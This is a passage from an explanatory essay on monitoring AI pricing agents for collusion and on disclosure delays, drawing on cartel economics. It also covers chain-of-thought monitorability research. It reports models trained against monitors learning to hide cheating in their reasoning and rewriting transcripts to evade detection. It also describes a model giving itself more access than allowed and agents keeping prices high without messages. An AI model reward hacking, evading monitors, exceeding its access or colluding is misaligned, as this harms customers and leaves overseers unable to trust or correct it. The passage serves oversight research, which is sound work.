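Shutting down one agent still reveals information to any agent that keeps running. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, by Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, criticises security tools that ignore what a program reveals by stopping. If a program counts upwards in public and stops at a secret number, anyone watching learns the whole number. Similarly, a monitor that may stop agent A in any of 20 rounds, or not at all, has 21 possible outcomes and can reveal up to 4.4 bits to agent B. The operator can prevent most of this leakage by stopping every agent on the task together, including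 those it doesn't suspect, and clearing their memories before any of them restart. This makes false alarms more disruptive, so it is best to decide before the agents start which kinds of harm justify a full shutdown.

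## What agents learn about the monitor through training

A developer that keeps the monitor's records and alerts away from running agents can still pass what the monitor saw to the next version through training. If the monitor's verdict counts toward the reward, training makes flagged conduct rarer and approved conduct more common. Training is much slower than an alert, so agent A won't learn agent B's next price this way. But A can learn things that stay true for longer, such as how sellers like B respond to a price cut or which kinds of reasoning the monitor flags.

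Training also changes agents that the monitor never flagged. Suppose a thousand sellers use copies of one model, and the monitor flags one copy for writing "if A drops, match it for five rounds". If the developer penalises that reasoning, the update changes the weights that all the copies share. Every copy becomes a little less likely to write that sentence, but not necessarily less likely to match price cuts.

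### Training with a central critic

Researchers have long used a privileged view to train groups of agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions, and a training program makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. This is difficult with several agents because each one's reward depends on what the others do, and all the agents are changing at once. The usual solution is centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant approach for cooperative agents. The training program has access to everything, but each trained agent acts only on its own observations.

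An influential version comes from Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. Each agent has an actor, which chooses its actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward those actions will bring. The actor sees only its own agent's observations, while the critic sees every agent's observations and actions. After each round, the training program moves the critic's estimate closer to the reward the agent received plus the reward the critic expects later. It then adjusts the actor in the direction

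∇J(θᵢ) = E[∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) · Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)].

Here θᵢ represents the actor's adjustable settings, J is the agent's expected total reward, and πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that agent i takes action aᵢ after observing oᵢ. Qᵢ is the critic's estimate, based on all agents' observations x and actions. An agent becomes more likely to repeat an action when this estimate is high. The developer discards the critics once training ends.

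Suppose a developer trains both sellers' agents together. Each seller earns 10 if both prices are high and 6 if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 14 and the other earns 2. Early in training, each agent sets a high price half the time. The sellers' combined profit then averages 18 when agent A prices high and 14 when it prices low, and the same holds for agent B. If the reward is this combined profit, the updates push both agents toward high prices. The basic algorithm in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) works this way, with a single critic that estimates the value to the whole group and guides every agent's update.

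Once deployed, both agents would charge high prices without exchanging a message or seeing each other's plans, because the coordination is already in their weights. A noninterference test on the running system would not detect this, because changing B's plan would not change anything A sees.

A critic with access to everything doesn't produce a cartel by itself, though. If each agent's reward were its own seller's profit, A would earn 6 on average from a high price and 10 from a low one, so the updates would push both agents toward low prices. But over repeated rounds, a critic could learn that a price cut now leads to retaliation later, and the agents might then learn to keep prices high.

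Lowe and colleagues showed that agents can learn to coordinate in this way. In one task, two agents had to reach a target landmark without revealing to an adversary which of two landmarks was the target. The agents could see where everyone was but sent no messages. They learned to cover both landmarks and succeeded about 94% of the time. Central critics also helped agents learn to communicate. When a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, the listener reached the right one 84% of the time, compared with 32% for a similar method without central critics. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) found in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the extra information doesn't always help.

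*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines centralised training broadly, as any use of information during learning that the agents won't have when they run. A collusion monitor's verdict is information of this kind. A developer who adds verdicts to the reward is therefore using the monitor as part of a central critic, even if the aim was only to discourage collusion.

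### Penalising the reasoning

With language models, the main worry is that training will make the monitor less reliable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that training directly on a model's reasoning may make that reasoning a less faithful account of how the model reached its decision. It cites an OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues (2025), which found that a model penalised for reasoning about cheating can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

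*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three tasks using small models. In a programming task based on one of OpenAI's, the model's code had to pass three tests, but the model could see only two of them. It could cheat by writing code that worked only for those two. In a maths task, the grader wrongly accepted any negative number. In the third task, the model translated theorems into the proof-checking language Lean, and the grader accepted anything that compiled, even a meaningless statement. A monitor read the model's reasoning, but not its answer, and judged whether it was cheating.

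When the researchers added a reward for reasoning that the monitor judged honest, the monitor became less accurate on all three tasks. On the programming task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then it learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor and went back to cheating. A developer who checked at step 400 would have concluded that the reward worked.

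Anyone who judges reasoning by how thorough it looks could easily miss the damage, because training with the monitor's reward made the reasoning look more thorough. Another AI model scored how fully the reasoning explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. On the programming task, the final score was 1.7 with the monitor's reward and 0.8 with training on the task alone. On the maths task, the scores were 3.3 and 2.1.

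Even when the monitor's verdict was kept out of the reward and only the answers were rewarded, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply on the maths and Lean tasks. The model would write sensible mathematical working, including correct intermediate steps, and then exploit the flaw in the grader. Korbak and colleagues suggest one way that training on answers can affect the reasoning. The same weights may produce both, so training the answers to look good can also make the reasoning look good.

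These experiments probably exaggerate the danger for more complicated schemes. The researchers encouraged cheating with hints in the maths task and examples in the programming task, and their monitor was a small model. Adding a minus sign also takes no thought, so the model's reasoning could drift without affecting its reward. Korbak and colleagues argue that on hard tasks, models must use their written reasoning as working memory. Agents that need to work out how to punish a price cut would therefore find it harder to keep the plan out of their reasoning.

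Some of the damage can be repaired. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), the researchers started with a version of the programming model that they had selected because it hid its cheating well. A monitor caught only 1.4% of its cheating. They then trained it further without any feedback from a monitor, and rewarded reasoning that made the model's output easier to predict. If the model makes several attempts at a task, the reward for an attempt with reasoning z and output o is based on

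log [p(o | z) / average of p(o | zₖ) over all attempts k].

If an output has an 80% chance given its own reasoning, and a 20% chance on average across the reasoning from all the attempts, its reasoning provides log₂(80/20) = 2 bits of information about it. The researchers divide this figure by the length of the output. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

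After this training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning explained little of the improvement, since a model rewarded just for length reached only 3.9% detection. The model doesn't learn what a particular monitor looks for, because the training uses no monitor. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating, so a developer can't rely on this training to repair the damage afterwards.

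### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

Some developers try to keep the reasoning away from the programs and models that assign rewards, but in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed mistakes. In an April risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from office tasks, tasks operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and maths tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

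Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In a test of whether models can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time with long reasoning, up from about 0% for earlier models. The error doesn't obviously explain the rise, since Opus 4.6 had it too.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also describes an earlier error of this kind, near the end of Opus 4.6's training, that affected less than 0.01% of samples. Redwood argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. A random sample of 100 will include at least one input containing reasoning 99.98% of the time if 8% of inputs contain it, but only about 1% of the time if 0.01% do.

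Redwood also proposes an automated test in which developers change only the reasoning in a recorded episode and see whether the reward changes. This is a noninterference test applied to the reward, and it can cover far more episodes than a person could read.

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded models' chains of thought during RL by building a system to search past training runs for such mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and its measure of how well monitors can work from the reasoning stayed fairly constant. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure.

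The reviewer mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that the mistake probably did little harm, but notes that these tests could miss a rare effect. If the model mentioned a goal of seeking power in one in 1,000 of the affected attempts, and the grader gave only those a worse score, this would involve just 15 of every million attempts overall. The model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in OpenAI's measurements. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed mentions of such goals or similar warning signs at roughly 3%. The same limitation matters for a collusion monitor, because collusive reasoning may also be too rare to affect an average.

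Later models can inherit these habits. Anthropic starts Claude's training partly with transcripts from earlier models. That chain of models goes back to ones that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

### What agents can do with feedback or a warning

Anthropic has also tested how well a model that gets feedback can evade a monitor. It took transcripts of cheating that its training monitor reliably detected, and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be less detectable. With one attempt and no feedback, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still flagged every kind of cheating often enough for Anthropic to treat the cheating as a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts over ten rounds, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model reduced detection of about 40% of the cheats to below that level.

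The test can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the extra attempts. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt condition unrealistically hard on the monitor, because Anthropic doesn't train its models against this monitor. A developer that did train against it would give its model both feedback and many more attempts.

Das and colleagues (2026), cited in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, likewise found that a probe with a fixed threshold catches fewer colluding agents when they have been warned that they are being monitored, although it still ranks them almost as well as before. Training could have a similar effect, so an operator should recheck the threshold after every update.

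Models currently seem to have trouble controlling their written reasoning, which OpenAI describes as reassuring for safety. But experiments by Anwar and colleagues suggest that even a small model can learn to write misleading reasoning if training rewards it, without being good at hiding its reasoning on request.

### Whether to train on the monitor's findings

Training on the privileged view makes the monitor's results unreliable as evidence of whether the training worked, which is the main reason never to do it. If the monitor flags less collusion after an update, the agents may be colluding less, or they may be leaving fewer traces that the monitor recognises. The monitor's results don't distinguish between these cases, and the change affects every copy of the model. Anthropic's policy is not to train against monitors that read reasoning or activations, but it made an exception for filters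 on some training data, in addition to the technical error.

But a monitor is of limited use if nobody corrects the problems it finds. If the marketplace detects the same model colluding month after month and the developer never changes the model, customers will keep overpaying. Korbak and colleagues also accept that developers might reasonably supervise a model's reasoning if this made the model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

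Anthropic tries to correct problems without training against the monitor that found them. Its staff look for the cause and write a small, separate evaluation that recreates the problem. They use this evaluation to develop a correction, which they train on a third set of data. They use the original monitor as a final test and don't adjust the correction to satisfy it. For example, in early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access than it should have. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this but gave no reward for finishing the job, so the model had nothing to gain from breaking the rules more discreetly. It has deliberately left some other problems alone because it hasn't studied their causes well enough.

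Even this approach returns some information to the models. Korbak and colleagues warn that using a monitor to find and fix flaws in training tasks could put evolutionary pressure on reasoning over many training runs, because developers would correct only the misbehaviour that the monitor detected and the rest would survive.

This pressure can be far weaker than a reward. If the monitor flags 1% of episodes, each verdict carries at most about 0.08 bits, so using the verdicts as a reward over a million episodes gives at most about 81,000 bits. If a developer instead trains ten candidate models and releases the one that the monitor flags least, the choice carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Even a few bits can do harm, because if one candidate colludes but hides it well, the developer could easily choose that one.

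The safest approach for the two sellers' agents would be to correct the incentive and leave their reasoning alone. A developer that finds its agents colluding could remove any reward for joint profit and train each agent without access to the other's private state. It should also keep a reserve monitor, built differently from the main one, and never use its findings to choose or train models. If the main monitor raises fewer alarms after an update but the reserve monitor does not, the agents have probably learned to avoid detection by the main monitor.

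## Why a delay in releasing information can weaken or strengthen collusion

If some of what a monitor sees will reach the agents anyway, through training, public reports or court cases, the operator can still decide when. Regulators have tried delaying the release of information to weaken suspected cartels. *Anticipatory Responses and Coordinated Bidding in the Colombia Wholesale Energy Market* (Bernasconi, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Colombia's regulator raised the delay before publishing electricity bids from two days to 90. The usual argument for a delay is that a cartel member who secretly undercuts the agreed price profits until the others find out, so a longer wait makes cheating more attractive and the agreement harder to keep. But economists have also found conditions in which colluders do better when they know less or find out later.

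### Who has to wait

The operator can delay the information for the agents and the public while showing it to the monitor immediately, or it can delay it for the monitor too. In both cases, two colluding sellers wait equally long to find out whether the other has cheated.

If the monitor also has to wait 90 days, nobody can start investigating before then. At the overcharge in Lee and Park's pricing game, a customer who buys once a day would have overpaid by about 40 by that point. The only advantage of making the monitor wait is that it can't leak information it hasn't received. That might suit records used only in a yearly audit, but a monitor meant to stop collusion needs to see prices and plans immediately.

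### How long a cartel can survive without news

Suppose each seller earns C a day while both keep to the agreement, and N a day under ordinary competition. A seller who secretly undercuts the other earns D a day for L days, until the other finds out and both compete from then on. Tomorrow's profit has weight δ relative to today's, where δ is between 0 and 1.

A seller who always keeps to the agreement earns a total of C/(1 − δ), counting later days at their reduced weight. A seller who cheats earns D for L days and N afterwards, which comes to

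[D(1 − δᴸ) + Nδᴸ] / (1 − δ).

Keeping to the agreement pays at least as well if C ≥ D(1 − δᴸ) + Nδᴸ, or

δᴸ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

Bernasconi and colleagues use the same comparison for Colombian power plants, with estimated profits in place of C, D and N.

If C is 10, D is 15 and N is 5, the right-hand side is 5/10, or 0.5. With δ at 0.99, the condition holds for any lag up to 68 days, so a two-day lag permits collusion and a 90-day lag prevents it. With δ at 0.999, the condition holds for any lag up to 692 days, so a 90-day lag does not prevent collusion. A seller who could win a very large order by cheating might earn 55 instead of 15, which raises the right-hand side to 0.9. Much shorter lags would then prevent collusion.

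| Daily δ | Longest lag the cartel survives if cheating pays 15 | Longest lag if cheating pays 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 days | 1 day |
| 0.99 | 68 days | 10 days |
| 0.999 | 692 days | 105 days |

When the condition holds, collusion can last, but the sellers may still fail to agree on it. The lag ends as soon as the other seller learns of a price cut by any means. If the marketplace shows every posted price, B sees a cut immediately, so delaying the monitor's records makes no difference. Even when sellers quote prices privately, B may notice that its customers have left, and with only two sellers, it will soon guess who has them.

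A delay weakens collusion much more when a monitor can see everything immediately. Suppose the monitor has a 1% chance each day of discovering the arrangement and forcing both sellers to compete, whether or not one of them is secretly cheating. Future profit then loses a further 1% of its value for each day the sellers must wait for it, so δ falls from 0.999 to 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.989. The longest lag the cartel can survive drops from 692 days to 62. A 90-day delay, which would not break the cartel on its own, now does so even without a fine. If the monitor also has to wait 90 days, it adds none of this pressure during that time.

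### How patient an AI agent is

For a company, δ depends partly on interest rates. At 15.1% a year, the rate Bernasconi and colleagues use, the daily δ is about 0.9996. If cheating paid 15 a day, a cartel of such companies would survive a delay of almost five years. A 90-day delay would break it only if cheating paid more than about 150 a day, or 15 times the collusive profit.

An AI agent can act as if it discounts future profit by a factor δ without calculating interest. Its training or instructions may make it care about profits over a year or only about the next sale. The chance that the agreement will end also lowers δ. If there is a 1% chance each day that the operator replaces one of the agents with a version that ignores the agreement, the daily δ is at most 0.99, however much the agents value future profit.

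Replacement has this effect only if the new agent doesn't take over its predecessor's arrangement. If it inherits notes such as "match B's price, and punish cuts for five rounds", the collusion can continue, and the relevant δ is the owner's. Restarting an agent every night has much the same effect. If B loses its memory, it can't punish yesterday's price cut unless it finds the cut in its notes or a public record. A fixed replacement date that both agents know may weaken collusion further, because neither has anything to lose by cheating on the last day, and that makes collusion less stable on the day before too.

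A delay can be useless against collusion if A and B run the same model with the same instructions, because they may tend to cut prices at the same moment. Each would then earn 5, not the 15 it would get by cheating alone, so there would be little temptation for the delay to increase. A delay can also be useless against agents that learned to charge high prices during joint training and keep doing so out of habit. The condition assumes that sellers keep prices high only because they fear punishment.

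### Why late reports can prevent mistakes

The calculation so far assumes the record shows exactly who cut prices. Real evidence is often unclear, since B's sales may fall either because A undercut it or because fewer customers came. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) showed that this uncertainty can reverse the effect of a delay.

Suppose a daily public report rates the cartel's sales as good or bad. The report is bad on 20% of days when both sellers keep to the agreement, and on 60% of days when one secretly cheats. Cheating for a day earns an extra 5. To deter it, the sellers start a price war after every bad report. Cheating raises the risk of a war by 40 percentage points, so the war has to cost each seller 5/0.4, or 12.5. But wars also follow the 20% of days when the report is bad even though neither seller cheated. These wars cost each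 seller 2.5 a day on average, which cuts daily profit from 10 to 7.5.

Now suppose the marketplace publishes the same reports three at a time, and the sellers start a war only if all three are bad. If both were honest, this happens with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. If one of them cheated for a day, it happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.024. The war now has to cost 5/0.016, or 312.5, but it is so rare that it costs an honest seller an average of only 2.5 every three days. In this example, the delay raises the average profit from collusion to about 9.17 a day.

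The sellers gain only because nobody sees the reports early. If A saw a good report on the first day, it would know that no war could follow this batch, and it could cheat on the next two days without risk. The sellers must also be patient, because the rare war would have to last about 75 days, ignoring interest, compared with five days under daily reports. An impatient seller might not care enough about its later days to be deterred.

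When sellers can see one another's conduct perfectly, a lower interest rate, faster moves and faster reports all help cooperation in the same way, according to Pearce and colleagues. When sellers see it imperfectly, a lower interest rate still helps, but faster reports make cooperation harder if the interest rate is already low. A marketplace should therefore be more careful about delaying rough sales figures than exact bids. Batching alerts carries a similar risk because it could also keep a cartel from overreacting to chance.

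### Cartels that hide information from their own members

Some cartels have chosen to limit the information their members share. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so that everyone learned only the total. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene gave their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. These cartels were plainly illegal, so they probably weren't hiding individual figures to comply with antitrust law. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) offer the explanation that detailed information helps members catch cheats and set better prices, but also helps a member cheat more profitably.

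In their main model, each company has its own home market, where its costs are lowest, and agrees to stay out of the others' markets. Suppose demand in company B's market is strong or weak with equal probability and seldom changes. With the figures from one of their examples, B charges 2 when demand is strong and 1.5 when it is weak, and company A would have costs of 1 per unit there. If A doesn't know whether demand is strong or weak, it can charge just under 1.5 and win for certain, or charge just under 2 and win only if demand is strong. Either way, it can expect to earn about 1. If A does know, it can pick the right price each time and earn 2 when demand is strong or 0.75 when it is weak, for an average of 1.375. Knowing B's recent sales therefore raises the reward for cheating by more than a third.

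In this model, knowing B's figures does nothing else for the cartel. If B invades A's market, A notices at once because it loses its customers, and A doesn't need B's sales figures to set its own price. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that under these conditions, and some assumptions about costs and signals, better information never makes market-sharing easier and can make it harder.

Hiding all information stops helping a cartel when companies can't always detect an invasion. In another example, the same signal quality determines how well a company can read its rival's demand and how often the cartel catches an unsuccessful invasion. Collusion is easiest at an intermediate quality, because an invader may then be caught without having won anything. With no signal, an invader that sets its price too high makes no sales and goes unnoticed, while with a perfect signal, a company invades only when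 it is sure to win. The cartel does better with less information when demand stays the same for longer, because old figures remain useful for planning an invasion.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct a case in which demand never changes and privacy still helps colluders, but their proof covers only values of δ between 0.148 and 0.149. A more complicated scheme could widen that range, though the effect seems to matter mainly where conditions vary. They describe the statistical link between market-sharing and coarse information in real cartels as weak. They also show that full transparency is best for colluders in some standard models where companies compete in the same market. The two sellers on the marketplace are closer to those models than to companies with separate territories.

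The explanation still implies that a monitor that publishes only totals could help sellers collude. The count of sellers planning high prices keeps each seller's plan private, but it is the same kind of summary that the graphite cartel produced with its calculator. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, find that a pricing intermediary should also disclose only part of what it knows about demand or costs to maximise its clients' collusive profit.

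### The secret bid in Kumatori

*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) describes a cartel that deliberately hid a bid from its members. Building contractors in the Japanese town of Kumatori took turns winning public contracts. In August 2006, five of them bid to rebuild a public housing complex that was about 17.5 times the size of their usual projects. A contractor could have made a lot of money by breaking the agreement on such a large job.

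The chosen winner, Imakatsu Construction, took unusual precautions. An employee of the contractors' association collected the building plans from the other bidders right after the official briefing, so they could not estimate the costs. On the day of the auction, a go-between showed each of them a slip of paper with a figure above 700 million yen, but nobody told them that Imakatsu would bid 630 million. The other bids were between 705 and 723 million. The gap between the two lowest bids was 11.4% of the town's maximum price, compared with an average of about 0.9% in the other auctions. According to the court, the conspirators wanted to make the winning bid hard to guess.

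For example, suppose two bidders have no costs, and staying in the cartel is worth 100 to the one whose turn it is to lose. If that bidder knows the winning bid, the bid can't exceed 100, because the bidder would undercut anything higher and keep the money. Suppose instead that a go-between draws the winning bid at random from between 100 and 200, so that the chance of it being at least b is 100/b. A cheat who bids 150 wins two-thirds of the time and so expects to earn 100, and any other bid in the range has the same expected return. Cheating is therefore no better than staying loyal, but the average winning bid rises from 100 to about 169, which makes the cartel more profitable. The go-between also has to make sure that the winner doesn't bid 200 every time.

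In a 2024 version of the paper, Kawai and colleagues fit a model to the cartel's bids and estimate that such randomising could have raised the cartel's profits by as much as 56%. The direct evidence for the secrecy comes from a single auction, although the court records make the motive unusually clear.

Secrecy helps the cartel only when a contract is large enough to make cheating tempting. On small jobs, the winner can simply bid the town's maximum price. The benefit also depends on what the town publishes afterwards. Kumatori published every bid, so the cartel could punish a member that had tried to cheat and lost. If the town had published only the winning bid, a failed attempt would have gone unnoticed, and in the model randomising would then give the cartel no advantage. An auctioneer may therefore do better to withhold the losing bids permanently than to publish every bid late.

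These results are easier to reconcile with the case for delay if we consider how cartel members would use the hidden information. If they would use it to check whether someone has already cheated, hiding it usually weakens the cartel. If they would use it to predict a rival's next move, hiding it can protect the cartel by making it harder for members to choose when to cheat. Bernasconi and colleagues note that the Colombian rule concerned information about past bids, so they could focus on how long a company could cut prices in secret. A marketplace could apply the same test to each item in a monitor's record. For example, A's exact price last month mostly helps B punish A for cheating, while B's demand forecast for next month mostly helps A decide when to undercut B.

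### Laboratory experiments

In experiments, economists usually pay people to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two sellers' problem. Each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let pairs of strangers switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment during a 60-second round. When partners could respond almost instantly, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions of the game. People cooperated less when they could change their moves less often.

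Noisy signals harm cooperation less than theory might suggest. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) compared players who saw each other's past moves exactly with players who saw a noisy public or private signal. Players kept up cooperation in all three conditions. With noisy signals, they used more complex and more lenient strategies, which reduced the harm from false alarms. *Private Monitoring Revisited* found that public signals led to more cooperation than private ones only when cooperating was costly and brought little benefit.

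Experiments have also tested a delay directly in games with imperfect monitoring. Subjects earned significantly more without the delay, which standard theory could not explain. This is some evidence that the benefit of batching noisy reports is hard to achieve in practice. To get that benefit, players would have to agree on an unusual rule, wait for a whole batch of bad news, and then carry out a very long punishment. AI agents might find such rules easier to follow than people, but none of these experiments used AI agents.

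Communication can replace some of the information that a delay withholds. The economist Fehrler reports that when players received only noisy signals of each other's moves, cooperation was stable only if they could communicate before every round. Players who could do so exchanged private information, coordinated better and forgave more. An operator that delays its records but lets competing agents chat may therefore gain little from the delay.

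### Committing to a record now and opening it later

A delay is reliable only if nobody can change the record in the meantime or release it early. To reveal any changes, the monitor can use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. It publishes the fingerprint of each day's record at once and the record itself 90 days later. Anyone can then recalculate the fingerprint, which won't match the published one if someone has altered even one price.

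If a record contains only the word "high" or "low", A can calculate both fingerprints and see which one the monitor published. The monitor should therefore add a random number of at least 128 bits to each short record before calculating its fingerprint, and reveal that number along with the record. It should also publish on a fixed schedule, because a fingerprint that appeared only on suspicious days would alert the agents.

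A fingerprint proves that a record hasn't changed since publication. It doesn't prove that the record was accurate to begin with, and its owner can still refuse to open it. To deal with a refusal, the operator can encrypt the record and split the key among several holders. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, any three of five holders can recover the key, while two of them together learn nothing about it. The method hides the key in a curve. For example, if the key is 7, the operator might choose the curve

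y = 7 + 2x + 3x²

and give the first three holders its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 23 and 40. Three points determine the curve, and with it the height at zero, which is the key. Curves of the same kind through any two of the points can reach any height at zero. Real systems use much larger numbers and calculate with remainders, so that the points give no hint of the key's size.

The five holders could be the marketplace, a regulator, a consumer group and an auditor for each seller. If each has an independent 5% chance of leaking its share, the chance that three or more do so is about 0.12%. The record is lost if three or more holders lose their shares, and the chance of that is also about 0.12% if each has an independent 5% chance of losing its share. But holders who talk to each other aren't independent, so the real risk of an early release is probably higher.

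Splitting the decryption key among several holders can't restrain a monitor that has already read the record. If the monitor has immediate access, the operator still needs barriers that keep the monitor's notes from the agents. If the monitor has to wait as well, the software that runs the agents can encrypt each record before anyone reads it, and three key holders could agree to open it early in an emergency.

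### Why an old record can still be useful

A 90-day delay does little against patient colluders, who only have to wait for the evidence. On the 91st day, an agent that has kept its memory, or a successor with access to its notes, can check the released record against its partner's promises and retaliate if the partner broke them.

Old records can also reveal things that are still true. Suppose B's price is high or low with equal probability and has a 10% chance of switching each day. After 90 days, the old price is no better than a coin flip for guessing the current one. If the chance of switching is only 0.1% a day, a guess based on the old price will be right about 92% of the time. A delay therefore protects daily prices fairly well but does much less to protect B's supplier costs or its rule for responding to price cuts, which may stay the same for years.

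If the released record becomes training data, it can influence agents created after the events. A new model could learn how earlier sellers kept an agreement going, even if the old agents' memories were deleted. The operator could publish old prices after 90 days but withhold the agents' reasoning for as long as sellers still use the strategies it describes. Developers would also have to keep the record out of training data, which is hard to enforce once it is on the public web.

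## What disclosure delays did in real markets

Electricity markets are useful for studying disclosure delays because the operator sees every seller's bid immediately and the regulator decides how long the other sellers must wait to see them. Colombia raised the wait from two days to 90 in 2009. One group of power plants cut its bids by 30% to 40% around that time, but before the new rule took effect, so the case is better evidence that the plants had been colluding than that the delay stopped them.

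### Colombia's power plants

At the time, 47 generating units sold electricity in a daily auction. Each unit bid one price for the whole next day. For every hour, the operator accepted the cheapest bids until it had enough electricity, then paid all the winners the highest accepted price. Hydroelectric plants had low costs and usually set this price, so units burning gas, coal or other fuels seldom made a profit in the ordinary auction.

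These thermal units earned their money by filling in when a power line failed or a winning plant couldn't run. The operator called on a substitute, usually one nearby, and paid that unit's own bid up to a cap. About 10% of the electricity came from substitutes. When several units could fill the gap, the operator chose the cheapest, which normally kept bids down. But if all the units in an area bid high, the operator had to pay a high price.

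Bernasconi and colleagues suspected 14 thermal units in the Atlantic region, owned by five firms. In 2008, these units accounted for 2.7% of the ordinary auction but 42.4% of the substitutions. The researchers chose the group by fuel and location; choosing the units whose bids later fell would have made the comparison circular.

Prices had risen throughout 2008. On January 6, 2009, the authorities met to discuss for the first time how to make it harder for the firms to communicate. On January 24, their adviser, Peter Cramton, recommended the 90-day delay, arguing that the existing rule let firms check on one another daily and punish any that stopped cooperating. The regulator adopted the delay on January 30, and it took effect on February 6.

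After January 6, the average bid of the 14 suspected units fell by about 43%, while other units' bids barely moved. Estimates of the drop that account for differences between units and for market-wide changes range from 30% to 47%. The researchers also looked for a sudden, lasting shift in each unit's bids, testing every date from December to February. They found one between January 6 and February 6 in 11 of the 14 suspected units and in 2 of the 33 others. Those two belonged to Emgesa, the only firm with units in both groups. However, five firms controlled the 14 suspected units, so their bids reflect fewer than 14 independent decisions.

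The bid prices also suggest coordination. Before the announcement, the suspected units often bid about four times the price that would have earned each unit the most if it acted alone. Afterwards, most of their bids were close to that price.

Some firms also seemed to know in advance about breakdowns at their neighbours' units. A firm would win in the auction and then declare its unit unavailable, and the neighbour most likely to replace it had raised its bid the day before. This happened too rarely to bring in much money, but it is hard to explain unless the firms were communicating. The pattern disappeared after the reform, though 63% of the suspected units' availability data for 2009 is missing. The suspected firms also became less likely than others to send commercial staff to the industry's technical meetings, which were meant for engineers.

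### What the plants were reacting to

On January 6, the firms could not have known that there would be a 90-day delay. The authorities were also considering legal action against meetings between generators and stricter control of the technical meetings. Bernasconi and colleagues argue only that the news made at least some firms pessimistic about coordinating in future. Members of a cartel have less reason to cooperate now if they expect it to end soon, and the same applies to agents that know when they will be replaced.

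After the delay took effect, the suspected units' bids did not clearly fall any further relative to those of other thermal units. The coordination had apparently stopped by then, so there was little coordination left for the delay to disrupt. The case therefore can't show how much a 90-day delay would have achieved without the announcement.

The main rival explanation is that the firms feared prosecution. On January 20, inspectors arrived unannounced at the four biggest generating companies to look for evidence of collusion. The inspected firms did not significantly change their bids, and most of the suspected units' fall had already happened. A summons in December also had no visible effect, but it was about firms exploiting their own market power and did not mention coordination. The January 6 meeting was the first sign that the authorities were worried about collusion, so it may itself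 have frightened the firms. The researchers' conclusion that fear of enforcement is unlikely to explain the whole reaction seems fair.

They also calculated whether the delay could have broken the cartel. With release after two days, all 14 units would have earned more by colluding than by cheating. With a 90-day delay, two units would have gained by cheating, and four more would then have had reason to follow. The first of the two would have gained by cheating with a delay of about 60 days.

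The simple condition for lasting collusion implies that, at Colombia's interest rate of about 15%, a 60-day delay is enough to break the cartel only if a day of cheating brings in about 43 times as much extra profit as collusion adds to an ordinary day. The most tempted unit must therefore have gained very little from the cartel compared with what it could gain by leaving. At an interest rate below 8.6%, the cartel could have survived the 90-day delay.

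Bernasconi and colleagues estimate that the collusion raised the cost of substitute electricity by at least 12%, or 11 billion pesos a month. This added about 2.5% to 3% to the total cost of electricity. These figures estimate the cost of the collusion, not of the two-day rule. The longer delay also had a drawback, because recent market information helps firms decide when to use scarce water.

A marketplace operator could use the method even if it doubts that the delay is useful. It could announce that it will soon make agents' records harder to see, and check whether any group of agents cuts its prices before the change. A sudden joint cut would be a reason to investigate. The absence of a cut would prove little, since agents may not read the announcement or may not plan far enough ahead to respond to it.

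### Alberta's hourly report

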